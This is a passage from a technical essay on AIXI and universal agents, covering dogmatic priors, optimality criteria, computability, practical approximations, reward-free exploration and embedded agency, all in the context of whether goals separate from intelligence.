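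The damage is surprising because the change to the prior is so small. The ordinary mixture keeps 1/200 of the weight, which corresponds to a little under 8 bits. By the reasoning about surprises above, the limit on bad surprises rises from $\ell$ to at most $\ell + 7$. A predictor with this prior would do almost as well as before, but an agent might lose almost all the reward it could have had. This is because an agent can avoid the evidence that would correct it, whereas the sequence corrects a predictor whatever it expects.

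Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. Suppose the agent has two buttons. The reference machine reads the first $m$ bits of every program as instructions about whether to swap the buttons at each step. Every sequence of instructions is equally likely, so a press of the left button is equally likely to count as left or right at each step, and past presses give no clue about the next one. Under this prior, percepts don't depend on what the agent does, so every policy has the same expected reward. An AIXI with this prior has a goal that none of its actions seems to help or hinder.

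Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, which seems a good reason not to choose them. The one behind the indifference prior, for example, has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. But they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One proposal is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs, but then the standard machine has to be chosen too. The requirement also wouldn't exclude every dogmatic prior, because the length of the imitating program depends partly on the length of $\pi$, and a policy like "always pull the first lever" is short.

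Whether the dogmatic prior keeps an agent following $\pi$ depends on the agent's goal. Under $\nu$, departing from $\pi$ leads to a reward of 0 forever. AIXI's twin minimises reward, so this is the best possible outcome for it, and it would depart at once. If the zeros didn't arrive, it would discard $\nu$ and go on with the ordinary mixture. If the reward were 1 forever instead, the twin would keep following $\pi$, and AIXI would depart from it and test $\nu$.

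| What the prior predicts after a departure from $\pi$ | Reward maximiser | Reward minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | Explores when it looks worthwhile | Explores when it looks worthwhile |
| Almost certainly a reward of 0 forever | Stays with $\pi$ | Departs and learns |
| Almost certainly a reward of 1 forever | Departs and learns | Stays with $\pi$ |

Two agents with the same prior and planner can differ enormously in how well they perform, simply because they have different goals. Each still chooses the best action according to its prior and goal. The difference appears only when someone compares their results in the real environment.

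### Optimality without a prior

Pareto optimality is a standard of performance that doesn't depend on the prior, but it can't distinguish good policies from bad ones. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI meets this standard. Leike and Hutter later proved that every other policy meets it too, when the comparison covers all computable environments.

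Their proof constructs, for any policy and any supposedly better rival, a computable environment in which the rival does worse. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. The environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival therefore isn't better in every environment. This works even for the policy of always pulling the first lever.

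The Legg–Hutter measure doesn't settle the question either, because it also needs a prior. AIXI gets the top score only if the measure uses the same reference machine as the agent. Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also proved that an unchanged AIXI can score close to 0 if the measure changes. This happens when the measure puts nearly all its weight on one environment, in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to a "heaven" that gives a reward of 1 forever. Any policy with a different first action then scores close to 1. With a suitable choice of weights, even a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

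Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, still describe it as a well-understood endpoint of machine intelligence. The two descriptions are compatible if each prior has its own endpoint.

A further possibility is to judge an agent by how it does in the long run, when its prior should matter less. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment, the gap between the best achievable value and the value of its own policy shrinks to zero. No policy can manage this in all computable environments. The weak version requires only that the average gap shrinks to zero:

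$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left(V^{*}_{\nu}(h_k) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_k)\right) \to 0 ,$$

where $h_k$ is the agent's history before step $k$, and $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_k)$ is the best that any policy could do from there. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI fails even this test, because it stops exploring too soon. Tor Lattimore later designed an agent called BayesExp that passes it, by adding bursts of exploration to an AIXI-like planner.

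An agent can pass this test while doing badly, because the formula compares it with the best it could do *from where it is now*. Suppose that one of the levers drops the agent into a pit, where every action gives a reward of 0 for the rest of time. Inside the pit, the best achievable value and the agent's own value are both 0, so the agent passes. Leike and Hutter call such places traps, and point out that an agent can become weakly asymptotically optimal by walking into one. BayesExp also has to try actions that it predicts are very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous.

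That puts the agent's long-run competence in conflict with its goal. For example, an agent that wants to keep a vase intact would have to find out which of its actions break vases. AIXI would avoid the more dangerous experiments, because they lower its expected utility, and would accept the risk of remaining wrong. Such exploration conflicts less with the goal of a knowledge-seeking agent, which is to learn, but that agent could still fall into a pit where there was nothing more to learn. Whether something is a trap also depends on the goal. The pit would be a good outcome for AIXI's twin, and an agent with constant utility can't fall into a trap at all.

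The conflict disappears under some conditions. An agent that plans as AIXI does becomes strongly asymptotically optimal without extra exploration if it can recover from every mistake, the present state contains everything relevant to the future, and the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages.

### Does the reference machine tie intelligence to goals?

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues that AIXI's dependence on its reference machine refutes the orthogonality thesis. The argument of Bennett (2025), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, has four steps:

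1. AIXI can behave arbitrarily well or badly, depending on its reference machine.
2. The reference machine interprets everything AIXI does, so it is a kind of body. All agents depend on their bodies in the same way.
3. No body is neutral. Each is biased towards some goals over others.
4. Intelligence therefore depends on the body, and the body favours certain goals, so intelligence and goals are not independent.

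Leike and Hutter's result is the first step, and Bennett (2023) gives more detail about the second in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*. He writes an agent's results as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ is whatever interprets the software, and $f_3$ is the world. Changing $f_2$ can turn success into failure even if $f_1$ stays the same, so he thinks it is a mistake to call $f_1$ intelligent by itself. He calls this mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes's division of mind from body. In *How to Build Conscious Machines* (Bennett, 2025), he compares reference machines to programming languages. If one language has a built-in command for the Fibonacci numbers and another doesn't, the sequence is simpler in the first.

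The third step rests on what Bennett calls an abstraction layer, which is roughly the set of things a particular body can express. He describes such a layer as "already goal directed", because it limits what can be described in it. He also scores how much room a body leaves for learning a task. Suppose an agent knows four correct responses to the situations it has met. In one body, the least restrictive rule that gives exactly those four responses in those situations also allows 16 responses to situations the agent hasn't met, so the task scores 16. In another body, the only rule available is a list of the four, so the agent has nothing to generalise from and the task scores 0.

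Bennett is right that performance depends on more than software. But a reference machine is a poor example of a body, because in AIXI's equation it only sets the weights of the hypotheses. A dogmatic AIXI can take the same actions as an ordinary one, and they work just as well, but it expects a catastrophe if it takes the wrong one. The first step is therefore about an agent's starting beliefs, whereas the third is about what its hardware can express.

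The argument works better if it sticks to beliefs. The comparison of the twins showed that a given prior can cripple an agent with one goal but not an agent with the opposite goal. This connects capability to goals only while the prior stays fixed, and the builder can choose another prior. To refute the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, Bennett would need a goal that no combination of beliefs and body could serve well. One of his own premises, that the right body can make any policy optimal, suggests that no such goal exists.

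The strong form also holds, at least as Yudkowsky defines it. A robot shaped like a fish would be bad at climbing trees, but it would be just as bad if someone paid it to climb, so the difficulty doesn't come from having climbing as a final goal. False beliefs work the same way. An agent that wrongly believes a lever destroys diamonds will leave the lever alone whether it wants diamonds for their own sake or for the money someone has promised it for each one.

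Bennett, however, is arguing against a different claim. In the first version of the paper, he called it the "strong" orthogonality thesis and defined it as the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. In the second version, dated March 20, 2025, he kept the definition but dropped the word "strong". If "independent" means that changing an agent's goal never affects how well it performs, the claim is false, and the fish example is enough to show this without a theory of embodiment. Bostrom and Yudkowsky didn't make that claim, though people who take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated" may believe it.

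Bennett's positive theory also supports orthogonality more than his conclusion does. He proposes that an agent should prefer the least restrictive rule that fits its experience, instead of the simplest. He proves that no other preference lets an agent with a given body learn more efficiently, if all tasks are equally likely. The agent would use this one method of learning whatever its task. How much it can achieve with the method depends on its body, which is a limit on capability. Bennett infers that advanced AI will be safer and more limited than people have supposed. The limits may be real, but they don't show that a capable system would have good goals.

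His deeper disagreement is about what a goal is. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, notes that Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as separable from goals, and prefers an approach on which the purpose of a system is what it does. On that view, a system's purpose can't differ from its behaviour, so the purpose of a chess program that loses every game is to lose.

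Leike and Hutter's results make this view more tempting than it sounds. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy, including a stored copy of whatever its twin would do for the first thousand steps. The two agents would then behave identically for those steps in any environment, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. But the first wants reward and has absurd beliefs about how to get it, while the second has sensible beliefs and wants to avoid reward. Someone with access to their internals could easily find the difference, because giving the first agent an ordinary prior would turn it into standard AIXI, while the second already has an ordinary prior and still avoids reward.

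## Does the separation of goals from planning survive limited computing power?

AIXI can keep its goal separate from everything else because it has unlimited computing power. It simulates and scores every future again at each step, so it never has to save time by storing an answer that holds for only one goal. A real agent has to leave out most hypotheses, look only a short way ahead and reuse earlier results. Any of these shortcuts could tie its planning to particular goals.

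### How far AIXI is from computable

Some problems are further beyond a computer's reach than others. A problem is computable if a program can finish and give the right answer. It is limit computable if a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, without ever signalling that it has settled. Problems higher on this scale can't be solved even in this sense unless the computer can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as whether a given program will ever stop. Leike and Hutter worked out how high on the scale AIXI and its relatives could be in *On the Computability of AIXI*.

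| Agent | Finding the best action | Finding an action within a small margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | At most one level higher | Limit computable |
| AIXI with an endless lifetime, original definition | At most two levels higher | At most one level higher |
| AIXI with an endless lifetime, revised definition | At most one level higher | Limit computable |

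Ties cause part of the difficulty. If two actions have exactly the same value, the agent's estimates may keep changing order forever, and no finite calculation can show that the values are equal. Allowing a small margin of error solves this. An endless lifetime causes another problem, because the original definition considers only futures in which percepts keep arriving forever, and no amount of simulation can show that a program will never stop producing them. Leike and Hutter proved that, for some reference machines, no policy that meets the original definition is limit computable, even with a margin of error. Their revised definition avoids this problem by calculating a policy's value one step at a time.

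These results assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, but they don't depend on what the agent is rewarded for. A built-in utility function can add a difficulty, because an agent that can't compute a plan's utility can't use it to compare plans.

### Choosing among all short programs

Hutter also designed AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ computing steps to choose each action. An agent that instead kept AIXI's equation and dropped the environments that are too long or too slow would still have to search every sequence of actions and percepts. With two possible actions and two possible percepts, looking ten steps ahead means checking $4^{10}$ sequences, about a million, for each environment. Hutter points out that in chess this agent would be sure to outplay only programs that search every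 line of play by brute force, which are very poor players.

AIXI*tl* therefore compares policies directly. Each candidate is a program that proposes an action and estimates how much reward it will earn. A candidate could win by exaggerating, so Hutter admits only programs with a proof that their estimates never exceed the reward AIXI's own prior would lead one to expect. The agent then works like this:

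1. Before acting, it writes out every string of $l_P$ bits and checks which of them are proofs that some program never overrates itself.
2. It keeps the programs with such proofs and discards any longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each step, it runs every remaining program for up to $t$ computing steps. If a program doesn't finish, its estimate counts as 0.
4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate, receives a percept, and returns to step 3.

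Hutter proved that no admissible program within these limits can justify a higher estimate than AIXI*tl*. The setup takes time of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$, and each action takes time of order $t \cdot 2^{l}$. A limit of 100 bits, enough for about 12 letters of text, allows roughly $10^{30}$ programs. A computer that ran a trillion of them a second would need 40 billion years to choose one action. The setup would take even longer, because the proofs are typically much longer than the programs.

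The theorem has other limitations. A program might act well without being able to prove that it does. One program may also have to continue a plan that another began, which Hutter compares to taking over someone else's game of chess.

A builder who wanted AIXI*tl* to make paperclips for their own sake could replace expected reward with expected utility in the condition the proofs must establish. The procedure would stay the same, but she would have to repeat the entire setup, because proofs that programs don't overestimate their rewards can't be reused for paperclips. She can still choose AIXI*tl*'s goal freely, but changing it later wastes an enormous amount of work, whereas AIXI needs no preparation for a new goal.

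### One program, several games

Joel Veness and colleagues built an agent that an ordinary computer could run. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes the program, MC-AIXI-CTW, which simplifies both halves of AIXI.

The agent considers only predictors that use a limited number of recent bits, between 32 and 96 in the experiments, instead of all computable environments. Each predictor is a tree that checks the latest bit, then earlier bits one at a time until it can make a prediction. Smaller trees get more weight, just as shorter programs do in AIXI. The agent uses context tree weighting to average over all the trees without listing them. To plan, it samples between 250 and 25,000 possible futures, depending on the task, instead of simulating them all, and it looks between 2 and 12 steps ahead.

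The program received only observations and rewards, not the rules of any task. It learned to find cheese in a maze and to play tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random. In another task, it could listen before opening one of two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a pot of gold. It also played rock-paper-scissors against a slightly predictable opponent, and a three-card version of poker against an opponent with an unexploitable strategy. On these and three other small tasks, it did about as well as possible.

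| Task | Steps of experience | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Three-card poker | 5 million | 0.1 seconds |

The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ states. The agent could see only the walls next to it and whatever was in its direct line of sight, and it could faintly smell nearby food. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

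One comparison shows that the world model and the planner were separate parts. In a harder version of the tiger task, the agent starts seated, can hear the tiger only while sitting, and must stand up before it can open a door. The program earned an average reward of 3.97 per step. With the same learned model but a cruder planner, which tried each first action and then acted at random, the average fell to −0.97.

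The experiments are weaker evidence about goals. MC-AIXI-CTW learned each task from scratch, and the researchers adjusted its settings every time. The experiments therefore showed that one design can learn many tasks, but they didn't test whether a trained agent could switch between them. The researchers also had to add exploration by hand, because an agent that looks only a few steps ahead often can't predict that new knowledge will be useful later. They had the program take random actions during learning, almost all the time at first and less often later.

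### Goals too hard for any limited agent

For an agent with unlimited computing power, reading other people's encrypted messages is nearly as simple a goal as sending them. Hutter's example is RSA, a cipher whose public key is the product of two large prime numbers. The rule for reading a message is to find the two primes and then decode it, which is short enough that AIXI would need little evidence to learn it. But if the primes are large enough, an ordinary computer takes impractically long to find them. An agent with limited computing power can therefore be much worse at one goal than at another, even if both have short descriptions.

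Yudkowsky's extreme example is the goal of making the SHA-512 hash of a description of the universe's entire quantum state equal 0 as often as possible. SHA-512 turns any file into 512 bits that look random, and any change to the file scrambles them. The best known way to get a particular hash is to try one input after another, which would take about $10^{154}$ attempts. Humans couldn't work out how to achieve this goal even if aliens offered them a fortune. Yudkowsky therefore writes that "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals" and limits the orthogonality thesis to tractable goals, those for which a search for good actions is feasible.

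Even with this condition, the strong form of the thesis is not trivial, because Yudkowsky compares the agent with one paid to do the same task. If the unpaid agent made only half as many paperclips with the same computer, the strong form would be false, and a defender couldn't excuse the failure by saying that the goal was hard.

Limited computing power can make a built-in habit of exploring useful, but this doesn't favor the paid agent, because a designer can add the same habit to an agent with any goal, as Veness and his colleagues did with random actions. A critic could object that an agent that cares only about paperclips would never be curious enough to study electromagnetism. Yudkowsky replies that the critic is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the agent does, and a sufficiently intelligent agent would have thought of it too. That reply works less well for limited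 agents, which can't always tell in advance what research will be useful. For them, a habit of exploring may take less computation than calculating the value of each experiment, whatever their goal.

The strong form is therefore still a claim that could be false, but it doesn't imply that limited agents can pursue all goals equally well. Yudkowsky also argues that nobody has given a reason why efficient agents should be possible for one tractable goal, such as worthwhile happiness, but impossible for another, such as paperclips. This puts the burden of proof on critics, but it doesn't prove that no such reason exists.

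### The price of being ready for any goal

An agent that might be given any goal needs to know more than an agent with a fixed goal. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much more in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent explores an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions in episodes of $H$ steps, without seeing any rewards. Someone then chooses a reward function, perhaps to exploit whatever the agent has failed to learn. Without exploring further, the agent must find a policy whose expected total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

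Their algorithm makes each state a temporary goal by assigning a reward for reaching it, then uses an ordinary learning method to find policies that get there. It follows a random mixture of these policies and builds a model from the results. It can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach, since they hardly affect the total reward under any policy. Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, the algorithm needs about $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Jin and his co-authors proved that every method needs at least about $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$. Learning for one known reward takes about $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$, so preparing for any reward multiplies the necessary experience by at least the number of states.

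A simple case shows where the extra factor comes from. Suppose a button sends the agent to one of 1,000 rooms, with unknown probabilities. If the agent knows which rooms contain prizes, it only needs to estimate its chance of landing in a prize room. Estimating that to within 0.1 takes on the order of $1/0.1^2 = 100$ presses. If someone places the prizes only after the agent has finished pressing, its estimate has to be accurate for every possible set of rooms, including the set whose probability it has overestimated the most. That takes on the order of 1,000 times as many presses.

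*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) closed the gap between the bounds for environments whose behaviour can change during an episode.

| What the agent knows about the reward while exploring | Episodes needed, leaving out constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Exactly what it is | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
| That it belongs to a fairly small known set | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$, if $\varepsilon$ is small enough |
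| Nothing | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |

As the middle row shows, preparing an agent for a thousand foreseeable jobs takes little more than preparing it for one, because the preparation needed grows only logarithmically with the number of possible rewards. An agent needs the full amount of preparation if it must be ready for every goal, including those nobody has thought of. These are worst-case results for environments without any helpful structure.

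### Giving a trained agent its goal

After reward-free exploration, the agent still has to plan for each new goal. Researchers in zero-shot reinforcement learning try to remove this step. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines a behavioural foundation model as an agent that trains without rewards and can then produce a good policy for any reward in a broad family without further learning or planning.

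Most of these systems rely on a separation like AIXI's. For any policy, a reward-free count can record how much time the agent will spend in each state. Suppose that in ten steps one policy spends 6 in the kitchen, 2 in the hall and 2 in the garden, while another spends 1, 3 and 6. If each step in the garden earns a reward of 1, the policies are worth 2 and 6. If the kitchen earns the reward instead, they are worth 6 and 1. In general, with $M^{\pi}(s_0,a_0,s)$ for the discounted number of visits to state $s$ after action $a_0$ in state $s_0$, the value of that action followed by policy $\pi$ is

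$$Q^{\pi}(s_0,a_0) = \sum_s M^{\pi}(s_0,a_0,s)\, r(s).$$

The counts contain no goal, and the reward $r$ is used only at the end. But there are far too many policies to store separate counts for each.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the usual solution. The system learns features $\phi(s)$ that describe each state, and treats a goal as a list of weights $z$, with reward $r_z(s) = \phi(s)^{\top}z$. During training, it learns a policy for each $z$. When a user supplies a reward, the system uses linear regression to find the weights that fit it best, then follows the policy it learned for those weights.

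The features limit which goals the system can handle. If they record only whether the agent is in the garden or the hall, no choice of weights can express a preference for one corner of the garden. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) states that the guarantee of optimality covers every reward that is a weighted sum of the features. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that one popular method, forward-backward representations, can in theory represent any reward because it learns its own features.

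*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) shows that a single representation that can optimize every reward needs as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10,000 dimensions, and a continuous world would need infinitely many. With any fewer dimensions, the system's estimates of value can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards.

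Such systems can still be useful. *BFM-Zero* (2025) describes a model that controls a humanoid robot and is trained in simulation without task rewards. Users can then ask it to follow a movement or maximise a reward they specify. Its training also uses recordings of human movement to shape its policies. This probably makes goals that call for human-like movement easier for it than others, which is a sensible bias for a useful robot.

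### Shortcuts that fit one goal

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* that efficient agents will tend to give up the ability to switch between arbitrary goals while running. An agent with this ability would have to learn and remember facts irrelevant to its present goal, in case they mattered for a later one. It also couldn't adapt its methods to the problem it faced or store answers to recurring questions.

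Storing answers can save a lot of computation. If a driver can choose from three roads at each of the next ten junctions, a planner that checks every route has to consider $3^{10}$, or 59,049, routes. A driver who goes to the station every day just remembers which way to turn at each junction. But if she needs to go to the hospital instead, the remembered turns are useless, while a map would still work.

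In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge calls the driver's method amortised, because the effort of finding a good answer is spread over many later uses. Most modern machine learning works this way. In model-free reinforcement learning, a neural network learns which actions are good, or how good each situation is, without explicitly predicting what will happen next. What it learns depends on the reward used in training, so its skill is not separate from its goal.

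One reply is that the orthogonality thesis doesn't require any agent to be able to switch goals. A driver who knows only the way to the station and one who knows only the way to the hospital have different goals but are equally efficient. Millidge's argument is therefore compatible with the weak form of the thesis. It is also compatible with the strong form, as long as agents that specialise in different goals can benefit equally from specialising. But it may be possible to infer a lot about a limited agent's goal from its abilities, as one can infer a driver's destination from the turns they remember.

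Some shortcuts also help with more than one goal. Knowing how to change gear helps with any journey, and the stored counts of time spent in each room work for many rewards. Ridel and Cohen's middle row also shows that an agent can prepare for many foreseeable goals without using the computing power needed to prepare for every goal. A designer can therefore choose how flexible to make the agent. She would need a separate argument to conclude that a narrow design uses the least computing power for demanding work.

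### What a general agent has to know

A recent theorem suggests that broad ability requires much of the knowledge that Millidge's specialist lacks. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent can achieve many different goals, an observer can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment from how it acts when given different goals. The result holds regardless of how the agent is built or trained.

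The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose pressing a button turns on a red light with probability 0.3, and the agent will press it 100 times. If the agent first steps left, it succeeds if the light turns on at most $k$ times. If it first steps right, it succeeds if the light turns on more than $k$ times. A competent agent will choose whichever is more likely to succeed, so it should step right when $k$ is 29 or less and left when $k$ is 30 or more. The switching point shows that the probability is about 30/100, even if the agent has never represented that number explicitly.

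The theorem makes several assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states don't change. The agent has at least two actions and doesn't act randomly. A goal may consist of up to $n$ steps to complete in order, and may offer alternative ways to succeed. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $P$ is the true probability of some result of an action, and $\hat P$ is the reconstructed probability, then

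$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

For $P = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 when goals can have 101 steps, and about 0.02 when they can have 1,001. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model. But an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action can be optimal without containing any information about these probabilities.

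Richens et al. tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the reconstructed models still had low average errors. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act randomly and agents that see only part of their environment. Acting randomly makes the reconstruction less accurate, but the agent still needs the knowledge.

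This supports the separation of goals from planning in one respect. An accurate world model can be used to plan for any well-defined goal, so a general agent contains the information that a goal-agnostic planner would need, even if nobody built it with separate parts. Someone could in principle extract the model and use it to plan for a goal the agent was never given.

Richens and his co-authors stress that the theorem proves only that a model is encoded in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem also assumes an agent that can already pursue many goals, so it leaves open whether a specialist contains a general model. A specialist with a hard enough goal might still need one. Making as many paperclips as possible, for example, would involve mining, transport, and negotiating with other people who need the metal. This is a reason to expect such an agent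 to have broad knowledge, but the theorem doesn't prove that it would.

### Adding a planner to a predictor

Modern AI developers usually train a large model to predict text and other data, then turn it into an agent. In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues compared this method with AIXI. They argue that training a model to predict an enormous range of data accurately can be seen as a limited approximation of AIXI's universal predictor, one that improves with scale. Other researchers have shown that a predictor could, in principle, do most of what AIXI does. Following AIXI's design, developers would then add explicit planning to get a general agent, including extra computation to search through possible plans before acting.

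Which part of the system contains the goal depends on how developers add planning. If they build a separate planner around the predictor, they can change the goal without retraining the predictor, much as a builder changes AIXI's utility function. If they instead train the model further with rewards, the same network may contain its predictions, its shortcuts and whatever it has learned to pursue, and changing the goal may require more training. Genewein and his co-authors consider it an open question how closely today's agent software matches the AIXI recipe, and how far models trained with rewards learn to make decisions internally.

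## Does it survive when the agent is part of the world it simulates?

Even a version of AIXI small enough to run on a laptop treats the world as separate from itself, exchanging only actions and percepts with it. But a real computer sits in a room that can flood, and people in the room can read its memory or switch it off. The formula for the best policy assumes the separation, because it requires a probability $P(h \mid \pi)$ for every policy the agent might follow. It is unclear what those probabilities mean if the world already contains the agent and whatever the agent is going to do.

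Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, seeing only the screen and acting only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials, and her decisions are events in it.

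Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic", and they think AIXI is a good model of how he works. They have no comparable model of Emmy, who is an embedded agent, as any agent we could build would be. If dualistic agents were the only ones that could be given any goal, AIXI would be poor evidence about real agents.

### A world too big to fit

A complete model of Emmy's world would have to include every detail of Emmy, including the model itself. The part describing Emmy would alone be as big as she is, so she cannot rely on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses an agent considers.

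AIXI's limit on bad surprises depends on the assumption that the true program is on its list. Demski and Garrabrant note that if it isn't, the agent still predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis, but its beliefs may never settle.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses: that it lands heads two-thirds of the time, or one-third of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and each tail halves them. When heads are ten ahead, the odds are 1,024 to 1. Sooner or later tails will be ten ahead, and the agent will be just as sure of the second hypothesis. It will keep switching between the two forever.

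Even if size didn't matter, AIXI couldn't consider a world that contains AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and isn't itself computable. It couldn't consider a world with a second AIXI either. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, trace the difficulty to Solomonoff's predictor. The predictor has to compute the next bit of every hypothesis without getting stuck on a program that loops forever, so it needs an oracle that can tell which programs will stop. Its hypotheses have no such oracle, and giving them one doesn't help, because the predictor would then need a stronger oracle to deal with them, and so on.

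### The action not taken

Emmy can also get into trouble by knowing herself too well. In an example that Demski and Garrabrant discuss, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and all it wants is money. Suppose it is certain that it will take the five. To work out what would happen if it took the ten, it has to use a conditional probability:

$$P(\text{result} \mid \text{take the ten}) = \frac{P(\text{result and take the ten})}{P(\text{take the ten})} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

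A version of the agent that relies on logical proofs does worse. It knows its own code and that of its simple world. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". If it proves one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

If the agent found a proof of the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", it would take the five, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. Given long enough to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

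This agent has a good goal and makes no logical error, but the way it compares actions is flawed. An agent that wanted paperclips could make the same mistake when choosing between five paperclips and ten. The problem therefore doesn't depend on the particular goal, but giving an embedded agent a utility function may not be enough to make the agent pursue it sensibly.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

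The most direct way to put AIXI into its world is to have it predict its own actions along with everything else. Researchers usually assumed that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter tried to prove it in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

AIXI's programs read the agent's actions as input. The hypotheses of "joint AIXI" generate the entire sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, actions included, and the agent applies Solomonoff's universal distribution $\xi_U$ to that sequence. When it considers an action $a_t$, it uses the probability of the next percept given the history and the action,

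$$\xi_U(e_t \mid a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}a_t),$$

and it then plans ahead in the same way as AIXI.

This makes the agent's own action a piece of evidence. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses about a button and a light. In one, the agent presses left nine times out of ten and the light is always red. In the other, it presses left one time in ten and the light is always blue. The buttons have no effect on the light, so AIXI gives red a probability of 1/2 whichever it presses. For joint AIXI, pressing left favours the first hypothesis, and the probability of red becomes

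$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times 0.9}{\tfrac12 \times 0.9 + \tfrac12 \times 0.1} = 0.9 .$$

The agent will press left if its utility function counts reds and right if it counts blues. The utility function plays the same role as before, but the agent now evaluates actions by a form of evidential decision theory, choosing the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken.

Joint AIXI's own actions aren't computable, so none of its hypotheses generates the true sequence. Because little can be proved about those actions, Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks them. They used a very simple environment that copies the agent's action, giving a reward of 1 for choosing 1 and 0 for choosing 0.

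An adaptation of a 2011 theorem about sequence prediction proves that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match the action, although a person would spot the pattern almost immediately. For ordinary AIXI, the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct percepts never falls below a fixed limit above zero, but for joint AIXI on one of these sequences, it falls towards zero.

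Wyeth and Hutter also found that Solomonoff's remedy for missing probability, scaling up the remaining predictions, partly repairs the problem. They proved that with this change the predictor learns any deterministic, computable environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes.

Suppose that at some step the predictor gives the correct percept a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.001, leaving 0.399 missing. Scaling both up so that they sum to 1 gives the correct percept 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998. This repair works on every sequence of actions, so the missing probability must have been going to silence, not to the wrong percept. A builder who treats silence as death would therefore get an agent that keeps expecting to die in a harmless environment.

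Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the repair works for environments with randomness, but the question is still open. The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly the agent learns. Joint AIXI might never choose any of the harmful sequences, in which case it could do well in practice even without the repair.

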